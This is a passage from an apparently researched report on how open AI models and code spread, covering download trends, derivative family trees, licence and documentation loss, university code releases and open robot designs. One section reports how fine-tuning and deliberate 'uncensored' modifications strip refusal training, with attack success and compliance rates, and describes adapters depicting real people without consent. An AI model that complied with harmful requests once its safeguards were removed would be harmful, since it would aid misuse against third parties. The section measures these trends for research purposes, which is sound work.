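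Total downloads take longer to reflect a change of favourite because they include earlier years. Qwen's total passed Llama's only in September 2025, by 325.4 million to 323.7 million. Six months later it was almost twice as large, at 942.1 million to 476.0 million. The gap is wider for downloads in 2026 alone. Hugging Face counted 2,045 million for Qwen, according to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*, and 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta, according to Fortune. Qwen had nine times as many downloads as Meta that year, but it has only 2.6 times as many derivatives, because people made many of Meta's derivatives when Llama was the favourite.

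A model family's share of new derivatives can fall even as their number grows. Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma each kept about 10% of new derivatives over the year to March 2026, even though both companies released few models. The Hub has grown a great deal since 2023, so 10% of new derivatives in 2026 could easily be more models than a much larger share was then.

This succession may also explain why Qwen grows at a steady rate while the ten largest families in Laufer and colleagues' data follow S-curves. Each of those families is one base model and its descendants, whereas "Qwen" is a brand that keeps adding base models. If growth from one Qwen model levels off as growth from the next picks up, the total can keep growing at roughly the same pace.

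DeepSeek's largest models are widely used but haven't produced correspondingly many derivatives. They account for 47% of downloads of models above 250 billion parameters, and in June 2025 DeepSeek V3 and R1 handled up to 75.6% of the open-model text on OpenRouter. Cost probably explains the gap. R1 has 671 billion parameters, so few people own the hardware to fine-tune it, while anyone can pay a service to run it. Counting only derivatives would badly underestimate how widely people use models of this size.

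### Broadcasts and chains

A model family can grow as a broadcast, in which everyone builds directly on the original, or as a chain, in which each person builds on the previous person's version. Laufer and colleagues distinguish the two with structural virality, a measure that Sharad Goel and colleagues devised for the spread of content online. It is the average number of parent-child links on the path between two models in a family tree, taken over all pairs.

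Suppose a model family forms a star, with one base model and four children. These five models make ten pairs. The base is one link from each child, so four pairs are at distance 1. Any two children are two links apart, through the base, so the other six pairs are at distance 2. The average distance is (4 × 1 + 6 × 2) / 10 = 1.6.

If the same five models form a chain, four pairs are at distance 1, three at distance 2, two at distance 3 and one at distance 4. The average distance is (4 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 10 = 2.0.

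The difference between a star's score and a chain's is small for five models but grows quickly with size. A star of *n* models scores 2 − 2/*n*, which never reaches 2, while a chain scores (*n* + 1)/3, which has no upper limit. For 147 models, the size of the Granite 3.1 tree, a star would score 1.99 and a chain 49.3. Trees between these extremes can still score low. If one child of a base model becomes as popular a parent as the base itself, the tree becomes two joined stars and scores only about 2.5, however large it grows.

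Laufer and colleagues found low structural virality in many families, though some lineages are nearly 40 generations deep. One deep lineage barely affects the score of a large family. For example, a base model with 10,000 direct descendants that have no descendants of their own, plus a single line of 40 generations, would score about 2.15, close to a pure broadcast. Laufer and colleagues don't trace the deepest lineages to particular makers, but a natural guess is that one person or program kept training or merging its own latest version. In that case, the depth wouldn't show that many people had built on one another's work.

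Fine-tuning rarely goes past the first step. Of the 191,072 fine-tunes counted, 40,922 (21%) have a recorded grandparent and 10,965 (6%) have a recorded great-grandparent. These figures overstate how often outsiders build on each other's work, because companies commonly publish a base model together with their own instruction-following fine-tune of it. If an outsider fine-tunes the instruction-following version, the new model has a grandparent even though only one outsider has done any work.

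Broadcasts may be so common for several reasons. Quantizations and adapters, which make up much of a typical family, seldom have derivatives. A company's original is usually the safest starting point because it is well known and general, while a fine-tune is built for its maker's purpose. Unlike improvements to shared code, improvements to a model rarely flow back into the original. Someone who improves a model normally uploads a new one, which becomes a sibling of the other attempts.

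Deep lineages also take time to form, and fine-tuners keep switching to new base models. If it takes two months for someone to fine-tune each new model, a fourth generation arrives eight months after the base model's release. The peak in new derivatives also took eight months to pass from Mistral to Meta. Missing parent tags make recorded lineages shorter still.

### Short attention, lasting use

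Developers stop talking about most models within weeks, yet the most downloaded models are old. According to the AI Wire, no model published in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded by August, and thirteen of the 25 had creation dates in 2022. Some of the thirteen are probably older, since the Hub's creation dates go back only to March 2022. Only one model was in the top 25 by both downloads and likes.

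Age explains some of this if the ranking uses lifetime totals, because a model from June 2026 would have had only weeks to accumulate downloads, compared with years for a model from 2022. But newer models are also far behind in current downloads. The 1.55 billion downloads of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 come to about 7.3 million a day. GPT-OSS 120B, one of the most successful launches in Lambert and Brand's data, had about 125,000 a day.

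The contrast makes more sense given that the small model is an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that software can find other texts with a similar meaning. Results from different embedding models can't be compared, so a company that has processed a million documents with one model would have to process them all again to switch. Many programs also download the model again each time they start. Few people have reason to talk about it, and it has only 5,156 likes.

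Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba released in August 2026, attracted attention much faster. 凤凰网, citing Hugging Face's autumn report, says it received more than 13,000 likes in its first month, a record pace for the Hub, and almost 19,000 in under three months. About two-thirds of those likes came in the first month, whereas GPT-OSS 120B had only about a quarter of its 90-day downloads after 30 days. The comparison is loose because the models are different, but it fits the general pattern that people notice a model at launch and then keep downloading it if it is useful.

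Lasting use extends beyond embedding models and old test scripts. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) applied the same one-year filter against automated downloads as Longpre and colleagues, and found that Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2, both from 2024, still had more than 500 million downloads in 2025, while Qwen2.5 models had more than 750 million. (The Llama figure is higher than Lambert and Brand's total for all the Llama models they track, so the two sources must count differently.) In Lambert and Brand's list for May 2026, almost two years after its release, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was still the most downloaded model with 7 to 9 billion parameters, at 152.4 million downloads.

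## What is kept and what is lost as models are modified?

A derivative starts from its parent's weights, so it inherits most of what the parent can do. But the parent's licence label and model card carry over only if the derivative's maker passes them on, and further training can weaken the parent's safeguards even if nobody intends it to. The conditions that a laboratory attaches to a release may therefore not hold for later derivatives.

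### Mutation rates

Laufer and colleagues borrow the word mutation from biology for a difference between parent and child in a recorded trait, such as licence, language or task. The mutation rate for a pair of models is one minus the traits they share, divided by all the traits that either of them has:

m = 1 − |P ∩ C| / |P ∪ C|

P is the parent's set of traits and C is the child's. Suppose a parent lists English, French and German, and its child lists French, German and Spanish. They share two of the four languages listed between them, so the mutation rate is 1 − 2/4, or one half. A model has only one licence, so for licences the rate is 0 if the child keeps its parent's and 1 if it doesn't. The average over many pairs is the share of pairs in which the licence changed.

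The mutation rate doesn't distinguish gains from losses. If someone adds Swahili to a model labeled English and French, the rate is one third, although the model has lost nothing. Laufer and colleagues found mostly losses. Large base models tend to be labeled with many languages, and their derivatives with one or a few, usually including English. But uploaders choose these labels, and a model fine-tuned on English text may still handle French well. Tasks change in 23% of pairs, for example when someone turns a text generator into a classifier.

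Laufer and colleagues also compared the full text of models' Hub records and found that siblings resemble each other more than they resemble their parent. Random changes would produce the opposite result, because two children that each changed one trait at random would differ from the parent in one trait and from each other in two. The children must therefore be changing in similar ways. For example, if a parent lists four languages and two people separately fine-tune it for English alone, each child has a mutation rate of three quarters relative to the parent, but the siblings are identical. Training software probably adds to the resemblance because it fills in the same tags for every user.

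### Licences

In 14.98% of 320,065 parent-child model pairs (about 48,000), the child has a different licence from its parent. Laufer and colleagues arranged the 20 most common licences in the order that best fits these changes. Google's Gemma licence and two of Meta's Llama licences come first, and 84% of the changes run from an earlier licence to a later one, compared with about half if the changes were random. The Gemma licence bans some uses, including generating pornography, and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include its terms. Its most common replacements, Apache 2.0 and MIT, have no such ban. But some licences late in the order impose conditions, such as requiring people to share modified versions on the same terms.

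Labelling a derivative with a new license doesn't cancel the original model's terms. Someone who fine-tunes Gemma cannot waive Google's conditions, so a derivative labelled Apache 2.0 may still be subject to them, and people who download it may not know that.

The rate for restrictive licences may be much higher than the 15% average, because permissive licences have few conditions to lose and bring the average down. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 63% of models with a recorded licence have a permissive one. The study also followed popular models into software on GitHub, checking that each program's code loads the model. In 35.5% of these links, the program had a permissive licence that dropped restrictions in the model's licence. Programs kept machine-learning licences, which often restrict how people may use a model, only 0.4% of the time.

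These figures probably overstate the number of legal breaches. A program that downloads a model from the Hub when it starts doesn't redistribute the weights, and its licence may be meant to cover only its own code. But anyone who reads only the program's licence will rarely learn that the model has restrictions.

Even permissive licences usually require people to pass on the licence text and a copyright notice. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked 4,077 models with permissive labels and found that 95.8% lacked the full licence text. Of the applications using models that did have the text and a proper notice, only 5.75% kept the notice.

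### Documentation

On average, a parent model's card is about twice as long as its derivative's, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivatives have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", so software probably wrote at least part of those cards.

A shorter model card isn't always a loss, since someone who quantizes a model can link to the original description instead of repeating it. The loss is more serious for fine-tuned models, because the original model's test results may no longer apply to them.

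Few models come with warnings to begin with. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, in *Responsible AI in the OSS*, examined 456,545 usable models that were on the Hub in June 2024. Developers had documented some evaluation for 15.9% of them and risks for only 2.2%. Among 789 models entered in a Hugging Face leaderboard, those with higher scores were less likely to have their risks documented.

People mostly download models that have some documentation. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) reported that in October 2022 fewer than half of the Hub's models had a card, but those with one received 90.5% of downloads. A card may contain little documentation, however, as some are only a few characters long.

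### Founder effects

Capabilities don't always spread easily between branches of a family. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) used Laufer and colleagues' dataset to study how open language models gained the ability to work with images. Vision-language models, which can answer questions about a picture, were rare in the major open families until late 2024 and then multiplied. The dataset records very few text models with vision-language children, which suggests that the increase did not come mainly from fine-tuners gradually converting text models.

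| Parent | Type of modification | Recorded pairs | Vision-language children | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text model | Fine-tune | 22,928 | 50 | 0.218% |
| Text model | Merge | 11,594 | 12 | 0.104% |
| Text model | Quantization | 10,487 | 14 | 0.133% |
| Vision-language model | Fine-tune | 1,526 | 1,005 | 65.9% |

Quantization can't add vision to a text model, so the 14 cases in that row are almost certainly tagging errors. The rate for fine-tunes isn't much higher, so real conversions may be rarer than 0.218%. Tagging errors could also explain some of the fine-tunes that seem to have lost the parent model's vision capability.

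In biology, a founder effect occurs when a few individuals start a new population and their particular traits become common among the descendants. Cebrian argues that something similar happened here: a few vision-language models introduced the ability, and their descendants inherited it. Of the fine-tunes that handle images, 94.5% have a parent that does too. Donut, a document-reading model from the Korean company Naver, is the parent of 28% of the fine-tunes in Cebrian's ranking of founders, and the top three founders account for 49%. (The ranking's percentages imply about 1,480 fine-tunes rather than 1,005, so it probably covers a wider set of models.)

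About 60% of vision-language models have no recorded parent, but many of these founders probably descend from a text model, because developers often build a vision-language model by joining an image-processing component to an existing language model. The second-ranked founder, *llava-v1.6-mistral-7b-hf*, includes the name of the language model Mistral in its own. The records are therefore good evidence that routine fine-tuning rarely adds vision, though they only weakly suggest that vision-language models arise independently of text models.

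The extra work took some developers much longer than others. In Google's Gemma family, the first vision-language model came about one month after the first text model, while in the Chinese GLM family it took about 26 months. A forecaster predicting when a new ability will spread through a family should probably watch for the first model that has it, since thousands of text-only derivatives may do little to make that model arrive sooner.

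### Models without safeguards

Developers usually train a language model to refuse harmful requests before they release it. This training is stored in the weights, so anyone with the weights can weaken it, sometimes by accident. In *SafeGene* (2026), fine-tuning models from five families for particular tasks raised the average success rate of attacks on their safeguards from 32.21% to 39.91%.

Other people remove the refusals deliberately and publish the result, often under the label "uncensored". Estimates of how many such models exist depend heavily on the definition. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025, *Consiglieres in the Shadow*) started with a small set of known examples and found others through recorded links between models and datasets. They identified 11,598, about two-thirds of the 17,104 models they examined. But they included models that never had safeguards, such as the base model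 Mistral-7B-v0.1, which had over 19 million downloads. Their count is reasonable for models that will answer harmful requests, but it overstates how many models people have stripped of safeguards.

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched the Hub for terms that suggest somebody has removed a model's safeguards. By 9 September 2025 the search had found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, well under 1% of the Hub. Sokhansanj then gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 of the modified models, which complied 80.0% of the time on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. The labels are mostly accurate, at least for the models tested. However, some of the search terms, such as "roleplay", could also match models whose safeguards are intact.

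Neither total separates new modifications from repackaged copies. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts them separately for repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It lists 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies, or about 2.4 copies per original. Three accounts made 52% of the copies. GPT-5 sorted the repositories, and nobody measured its accuracy against human judgments, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

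After a developer released a tool in late 2025 that automates the removal, the average number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that the number of models altered by one popular method also rose, from about 600 in 2024 to more than 6,000 in May 2026. The Hub grew only about fourfold between mid-2024 and mid-2026, so its overall growth can't explain the whole increase.

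The copies make these models hard to withdraw. If Hugging Face removes an original, other accounts may still have compressed versions, and Lin and colleagues found that 33% of the models they identified were also hosted on other platforms. 10a Labs argues that acting against the few accounts that make most of the copies would do more than removing originals. This approach would mainly affect future copies, though, since no platform can recall files people have already downloaded.

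### Adapters that depict real people

With image generators, much of the concern is about adapters that let a model produce realistic pictures of a particular person. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, collected every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site where people share image generators. From the site's launch in November 2022 to December 2024, users uploaded 34,439 of these models and downloaded them 14.9 million times. Four-fifths were tagged as LoRA, a common type of adapter.

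That count relies on uploaders' tags, so Hawkins and colleagues also hand-labelled 15,349 variants of two families of image generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux. They found 2,083 that depicted real people, 96% of whom were women. None of the model cards they examined mentioned the person's consent. Some of the people depicted by variants on Civitai were not well known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

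Uploads jumped in August 2024, the month Black Forest Labs released Flux. By December, 44% of the new Flux adapters in the Civitai sample depicted real people. The timing suggests that a better base model quickly led to more of these adapters, although other changes on the site could have contributed.

Hugging Face's rules already banned content published without the consent of the people it represents, but Hawkins and colleagues still found almost 200 such models there. Civitai's rules at the time banned sexual depictions of real people, but they applied mainly to images shown on the site, so an uploader could advertise an adapter with innocent pictures regardless of what people made with it after download.

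### From copies to harm

These counts show that altered models are easy to find and widely downloaded. They don't show how people use the models, because the models run on users' own machines, where neither the developer nor the platform can see the requests. According to WYSU, evidence of misuse is still mostly anecdotal, such as a claim in a pro-ISIS chat room that someone had used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives. Models without safeguards also have legitimate uses, including cybersecurity research and law enforcement simulations of terrorist attacks.

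Software built on these models gives a better idea of what people want them for. 10a Labs found 1,643 such projects on GitHub and classified 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious. But all the projects together had only about 11,600 stars (GitHub's version of likes), or about seven each. A project advertised as a malware generator may not work or may have no users.

Adapters that depict real people are different because each one has an identifiable target, and making it without consent can wrong that person even if nobody downloads it. But the Civitai total isn't a count of victims, because several adapters can depict the same person. Hawkins and colleagues didn't generate any images, for ethical reasons, so they couldn't tell how many of the adapters produce sexual or convincing images. They also couldn't count adapters that people make and share privately, which may include the worst cases.

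Many derivatives are probably never used. In August 2025, only 148,729 of the Hub's 1.92 million models had at least one like, according to Jewitt and colleagues. The repositories that Sokhansanj found had 43.1 million recorded downloads in total, not much more than the 38.4 million for a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Models from twenty accounts made up 85.8% of the repositories' downloads. These figures are a good reason not to measure danger by the number of altered models, but they are less reassuring about the danger itself, because someone who wants to misuse a model needs only one working copy.

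Some derivatives also add protections. The reusable adapter in *SafeGene* substantially reduced successful attacks on fine-tuned models with almost no change in their task accuracy (90.12% against 90.06%). *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) selected fine-tunes for testing from about 2,700 derivatives of four small models, including guardrail models as well as models with their refusals removed. The most downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues' data detects explicit images, and they suggest it is used for content moderation. None of the counts of altered models accounts for these added protections, so they can't show whether modification makes open-weight models more or less safe overall.

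## How far do university releases of code and models spread?

Researchers publish code with their papers more often than they publish trained models. At five leading machine learning and computer vision conferences in 2025, about 47% of accepted papers had training or test code in a public repository, and about 20% had model weights (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026, *Position*). Tracking university releases therefore means tracking code as well as models, usually starting with the number of forks.

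### What a fork shows

People may fork a GitHub repository to start a rival project, fix a typo, or bookmark the code. In *How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?*, Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner (2020) distinguish "social" forks, typically made to contribute to the original project, from "hard" forks, which split off as a separate line of development.

GitHub had 47 million forks of about 5 million projects in June 2019. The vast majority had no stars and no activity after they were created. Only 0.2% of forks had three or more stars, compared with 1.6% of all GitHub repositories. Many fork owners who write code never send any of it back to the original project. In nine JavaScript projects, only 14% of active forks had sent back a change that the original accepted, while larger studies found that about half of forks never do.

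To find hard forks, Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner first looked for signs of independence, such as a new name, at least 100 new commits or more than a year of development. This gave them 63,314 candidates. They then dropped forks with fewer than three stars, forks that had sent much of their work back to the original, and collections of homework or documents. This left 15,306 hard forks, about one in every 3,100 forks. When they checked 300 of these by hand, 14 looked like mistakes. They couldn't measure how many hard forks they had missed, and the three-star rule must exclude some that only a few people use.

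Robles and González-Barahona had earlier studied 220 forks notable enough to be mentioned on Wikipedia. Outcomes after a split differ greatly between the two samples.

| Outcome | 220 forks mentioned on Wikipedia | 15,306 hard forks on GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Both projects stayed active | 43.6% | 5.1% |
| Fork outlived the original | 13.8% | 51.3% |
| Fork faded | 29.8% | 43.6% |
| Both failed | 8.7% | no separate count |
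| Fork merged back | 3.2% | no separate count |

(Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner put the share in which both stayed active at 8.8%, but they include 576 forks of dead projects whose originals never revived. The table moves those to the second row.)

The Wikipedia sample probably makes coexistence look much too common, because people write encyclopedia entries about forks that succeed. In the GitHub figures, a fork that outlives its original hasn't necessarily outcompeted it, since the original's owner may have lost interest. Some forks that were active in 2019 will also have stopped since.

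Among hard forks that split from an active project, 83% show no later exchange of code with the original. Yet few owners seem to plan the split. Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner interviewed 18 developers, and more than half described starting with a social fork and splitting off after the original's maintainers ignored or rejected their changes. It may therefore be hard to tell early on whether a fork will become a separate project.

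### Forks of abandoned projects

Popular projects whose owners have given up are the best place to look for forks that carry a project forward. Coelho and Valente (2017) studied 104 of them in *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail*, all from GitHub's 5,000 most-starred repositories. The median project had 400 forks, but for three-quarters of the projects, even the most popular fork had 13 stars or fewer.

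The two clear exceptions were a fork of an audio player, with 1,080 stars and 70 contributors, and Google's fork of a programming tool for Android, with 6,178 stars.

Despite these low numbers, developers can continue an abandoned project. They often had little reason to, since 27 of the 104 projects had lost out to a stronger competitor and 20 were obsolete. Projects can also recover without a fork. In a separate group of 348 projects that had nearly stopped, Coelho and Valente found 35 that picked up again the following year, 14 of them after attracting new core developers. Serious attempts at revival are rare, but many last. Across GitHub, Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner found 1,052 hard forks of projects that were already dead, and 632 of them stayed active for more than two quarters.

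Later work looked at what forks contain as well as how many there are. *Fork Entropy* (Wang, Sang and colleagues, 2022) compared the files that outside contributors had changed in their forks of 50 projects. Its measure is the expected difference between two forks picked at random, which is low if everyone edits the same few files and high if people work on different parts of the project. Projects with more varied forks tended to accept more outside contributions and have fewer reported bugs. This is only a correlation, since a well-organised project might attract both varied forks and good contributions. But it supports the view that a raw fork count is a poor measure of how much useful work is going on.

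University code may be even less likely than other software to grow through contributions. Alrashedy (2023) points out that most research artifacts are snapshots from the time of publication, and an unmaintained project has no one to accept changes.

### How much code comes with papers?

*What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?* (Zhou, Brunke and colleagues, 2023) compared major conferences in three fields from 2016 to 2021. At NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, the share of papers with public code rose from 27.6% to more than 60%. By 2021 the share had reached almost 5% at ICRA, a robotics conference, and 2.6% at CDC, a conference on control theory, the study of how to steer systems such as aircraft.

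Some of this gap is surely real. Robotics code often depends on a particular laboratory's hardware, and control theory is traditionally a mathematical field. NeurIPS also began encouraging authors to submit code in 2019, the year of its steepest rise, whereas ICRA and CDC did not explicitly ask for it. But Zhou, Brunke and colleagues also searched harder for NeurIPS code, looking in the papers themselves and on a website that matches papers with code. For ICRA and CDC, they relied on the publisher's web page for each paper.

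A link to code doesn't guarantee that the code is there. Hicsonmez and colleagues used a language model to find each paper's code link, tried to copy the repository, and checked its contents without running the code. For NeurIPS 2021, they found likely links for 66% of papers, close to the earlier figure. They could copy a repository for only 48%, and only 38% had training or test code. Some of the missing repositories may have disappeared since, and the language model sometimes picked a link to somebody else's tool. Even so, the share of papers with code behind the link was probably well below 60%.

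| Conference | With code, 2021 | With code, 2023 | With code, 2025 | With weights, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 39% | 46% | 44% | 26% |
| ICCV | 42% | 48% | 41% | 25% |
| ICLR | 48% | 52% | 51% | 22% |
| ICML | 31% | 42% | 44% | 16% |
| NeurIPS | 38% | 46% | 49% | 17% |

These percentages come from dividing Hicsonmez and colleagues' counts by the number of accepted papers. Hicsonmez and colleagues describe a marked decline in code sharing at all five conferences in 2025, but the counts look more like a plateau, with a clear drop only at ICCV. The number of papers has grown so much that the total amount of released code is still rising quickly.

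Hicsonmez and colleagues measured reuse by counting repositories that acknowledge earlier ones, which usually means they contain borrowed or adapted code. They rejected forks and stars as measures, partly because some repositories that contain no code have thousands of stars. The number of acknowledging repositories was about 30% of the number of papers with code in 2021 and about 40% by 2025. The most acknowledged 20% of repositories received 81.5% of all acknowledgements, so most released research code probably has few derivatives, much like most models on the Hub.

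### Does releasing code bring attention?

Papers with code get more citations, on average more than twice as many according to Hicsonmez and colleagues. Zhou, Brunke and colleagues found that the most-cited 1% of NeurIPS papers from 2016 to 2020 all had code. Their results for robotics and control are much weaker evidence because, going by the shares above, only about 80 ICRA papers and 30 CDC papers had code in 2021.

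None of this shows that releasing code caused the extra citations. Suppose that well-known laboratories get 40 citations per paper and others get 10, whether or not they release code. Each group publishes 100 papers, but the well-known laboratories release code with 80 of theirs and the others with 30. Papers with code would then average about 32 citations and papers without it about 17, even though releasing code had no effect.

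Attention could also lead authors to publish code, since those whose paper is already popular have a good reason to tidy up their programs. Colavizza and colleagues cite research in which a paper's monthly citations rose after its repository became public. That is better evidence than a simple comparison of papers, but authors may choose to publish their code just as interest is growing.

Colavizza, Cadwallader and colleagues (2024) adjusted for some of these differences in *An analysis of the effects of sharing research data, code, and preprints*, a study of about 122,000 papers. They controlled for publication date, field, number of authors, number of references and the authors' earlier citation record. Posting a preprint was associated with 20.2% more citations and putting data in a repository with 4.3% more, but sharing code had no significant advantage. In their full model, the two terms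 that apply to code shared online nearly cancel out (0.099 and −0.110), leaving about 1% fewer citations.

*Open Science in Astrophysics* (2026) instead reports a 16% advantage for open code after adjustment. Both studies may be right about their own fields. About 85% of the papers in Colavizza and colleagues' data came from one publisher, PLOS, and most were biomedical. Colavizza and colleagues suggest that people outside computer science may cite shared code directly instead of the paper. Neither study covers machine-learning conferences, where reusing code is a much bigger part of the work, so any real effect there could be larger. Still, a good part of the twofold gap probably comes from differences between papers with and without code, rather than from the code itself.

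### Three kinds of descendants

The most successful university software can spread far beyond the university. In the 1990s, developers took over NCSA HTTPd, an abandoned web server from the University of Illinois, and their version became Apache, which came to run a large share of the world's websites. Berkeley's BSD operating system dates from 1977 and has several descendants that are still active. It is one of the few well-known cases in which the communities on both sides of a split stayed healthy. Both projects are famous because they succeeded, so they don't show how far university code usually spreads.

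University AI research often spreads as a method that other people apply to their own models. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes two examples that began with GPT-2. OpenAI had released GPT-2's full weights by November 2019.

The first is prefix-tuning, which Stanford researchers published in 2021. They adapted GPT-2 to a new task by training a small set of extra values that steer the model, rather than retraining all of it, so the method was an early kind of adapter. By October 2025 the paper had more than 4,000 citations. Many of those will be passing mentions, so the number of people who used the method could be much lower.

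The second is FlashAttention, published in 2022. A language model has to compare each part of a text with other parts, and storing all the comparisons takes a lot of memory when the text is long. FlashAttention computes them in small blocks, so it never has to store them all at once. The paper had more than 2,000 citations by October 2025. At least seven other papers in the CSET sample used the algorithm, including one that fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models for search. This is decent evidence of real use, because the sample has only 242 distinct papers and nobody chose them for their connection to FlashAttention.

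A family tree of models would not properly show either history. If someone uses FlashAttention to fine-tune Llama 2, the Hub can record Llama 2 as the parent, but it wouldn't normally record the researchers who made the training faster. Counting derivatives therefore underestimates the influence of universities whose main contribution is a method.

Uses of a dataset can go unrecorded in a similar way. Stanford's Alpaca project used an OpenAI model to write 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, and released them in 2023 along with a fine-tune of Meta's LLaMA. Other researchers later fine-tuned both Llama 2 and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca data, in a study of how fine-tuning can accidentally weaken refusals. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo is a descendant of the Stanford release, but no public hub would list it because the model is closed.

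### Weights as research material

Miller and colleagues studied what researchers do with model weights that they couldn't do through a company's website or API. For each of eight open-weight model families, including GPT-2, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen, they reviewed up to 100 of the most-cited papers that named the family in the title or abstract. Of the 516 distinct papers, 242 needed the weights. Most of the others only mentioned a model or used it in ways that a closed model would also allow.

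| Use of the weights | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% |
| Examining a model's internals | 27% |
| Compression | 27% |
| Other modifications | 16% |
| Continued pretraining | 8% |
| Combining models | 8% |
| Testing hardware | 1% |

The shares total more than 100% because many papers used the weights in several ways. For comparison, Miller and colleagues looked at papers that used GPT-4 or Claude 3, and all of those papers relied on prompting. A separate search found eight papers that fine-tuned OpenAI models through the company's interface, which limited how much data researchers could upload and how much of the training they could observe.

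Some of these papers produced new releases of their own. Researchers at Cairo University combined a model for reading chest X-rays with a language model to draft radiology reports, and published the combined model and the code. Nvidia researchers compressed a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model to 8 billion parameters and released the smaller model's weights.

The study is good evidence that open weights make certain kinds of research possible, but it can't show how much any one release added. If Meta had kept Llama 2 private, many of the same researchers would presumably have used Mistral or Falcon. The figure of 258 also isn't an estimate of how many papers have used open weights, because Miller and colleagues capped the number they read for each family and missed papers that mention a model only in the main text. For example, 1,163 papers with at least two citations named GPT-2 in the title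 or abstract, and the team reviewed 100 of them.

### Universities and companies

In the CSET sample, 87% of the papers had at least one university author and 50% had a company author. The university share is high partly because academics publish more of their work. None of the eight model families came from a university, so the study can't compare how far university and company models spread. Universities appear in the sample mainly as users and modifiers of other organisations' models, which makes sense given the cost of training a large model from scratch.

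One small comparison exists for code. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (2025) gives fork counts for software that checks AI systems for bias and related problems. AIF360, which IBM started, had 838 forks, Fairlearn had 418 and Microsoft's Responsible AI Toolbox had 361. DecodingTrust, an academic project, had 55. The gap is large, but these are four projects from a narrow field, and DecodingTrust is several years younger than AIF360. Companies can also pay people to maintain and promote their tools, so the difference may have little to do with the quality of the original code.

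Companies and universities can also release different things. Hicsonmez and colleagues describe a common compromise in which a company publishes a model's weights and the code to run it but keeps the training code, whereas other researchers expect academics to share everything. A company's release may therefore be easier to use, while a university's may be easier to rebuild or change. The paper's conference figures don't separate companies from universities, so they can't show how often this happens.

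No one seems to have published a comparison of university and company models of similar size at the same age, although Lambert and Brand's adoption score would suit the purpose. Anyone attempting one would first have to decide what counts as a university release, since about 35% of the papers in the CSET sample had both university and company authors. Stable Diffusion, the parent of many of the image adapters in the previous section, grew out of research at universities in Munich and Heidelberg, but the company Stability AI supplied the computing power to train it.

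## How quickly are open robot designs copied and built on?

To copy an open robot design, somebody has to build a machine from the published files. The SO-100 is a small desktop arm that the French company The Robot Studio designed with Hugging Face. The company's repository, *Standard Open Arm 100*, has shape files for 3D-printing the plastic parts, printer settings, an assembly guide, and a parts list with links to shops in the United States, Europe, China and Japan. It also has small test pieces, which builders print first and try against a Lego brick or a motor to check that their printer is accurate enough. The control software is in LeRobot, Hugging Face's open robotics library. Hugging Face's *LeRobot Humanoid*, a more ambitious release, adds files for simulating the robot and environments for training it.

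Permission to copy a design isn't much use without documentation, so a German standard, DIN SPEC 3105, requires both documentation and a licence, as Bonvoisin, Molloy and colleagues (2020) explain in *Standardisation of practices in Open Source Hardware*. By default, the documentation only has to be enough for a specialist in the technology, so a design can meet the standard even if a beginner couldn't build it.

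Some robot designs are announced as open before their files are available. According to It's FOSS's *Seeed Studio's Open Source Robotic Arm Promises to Lower the Barrier*, the electronics firm Seeed Studio announced its reBot arm before releasing most of the files, and planned to add the complete parts list in late February 2026. *Introducing Mobile OpenArm* announced a $9,000 mobile robot as fully open source, and a reader asked in reply whether there was a repository. Measurements of how fast a hardware design spreads should start when builders can get the files, which may be weeks after the announcement.

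Copying the files takes seconds, but building the robot means ordering parts, waiting for them, printing the rest and assembling everything. For a simple design, assembly may be the shortest step. XLeRobot (2025), the website of a project that uses the SO-100's successor, lists 67 minutes for assembling two arms and setting up their motors. Each new copy also costs about as much as the first. Parts for two arms cost about $230, including $167 for the twelve motors.

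Modifying a machine that somebody already owns can be much easier than building a copy. De Bruijn's *The Viability of Open Design* surveyed 386 members of the RepRap project, which develops open 3D printers. They modified hardware more often than software and expected other people to find the hardware changes easier to reproduce. Many of them had a 3D printer at home and could print a redesigned part overnight, which helps explain these results.

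### Reconstructing a family tree

Hardware has no equivalent of the parent field on the Hugging Face Hub. GitHub records forks, but someone who designs a new robot around an existing arm will usually start a new repository, so researchers have to trace designs through credits. XLeRobot's website lists the SO-100 and SO-101 arms, the LeKiwi mobile base and a project called Bambot as the robot's foundations. Academic papers often acknowledge or cite the designers whose work they used. A shop listing can also give a design's origin, as in RobotDigg's *MIT open source Joint Motor or DD Motor, Planetary Gear and Driver*.

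Some credits are stronger evidence of descent than others. A parts list that includes two SO-101 arms is good evidence that a design builds on the SO-101. Seeed named ALOHA, SO-ARM100 (another name for the SO-100) and four other projects as inspirations for the reBot, but that could mean anything from copied parts to general admiration. It seems safest to record a parent only where the parts list or design files show reuse, and to list other credited projects separately as influences.

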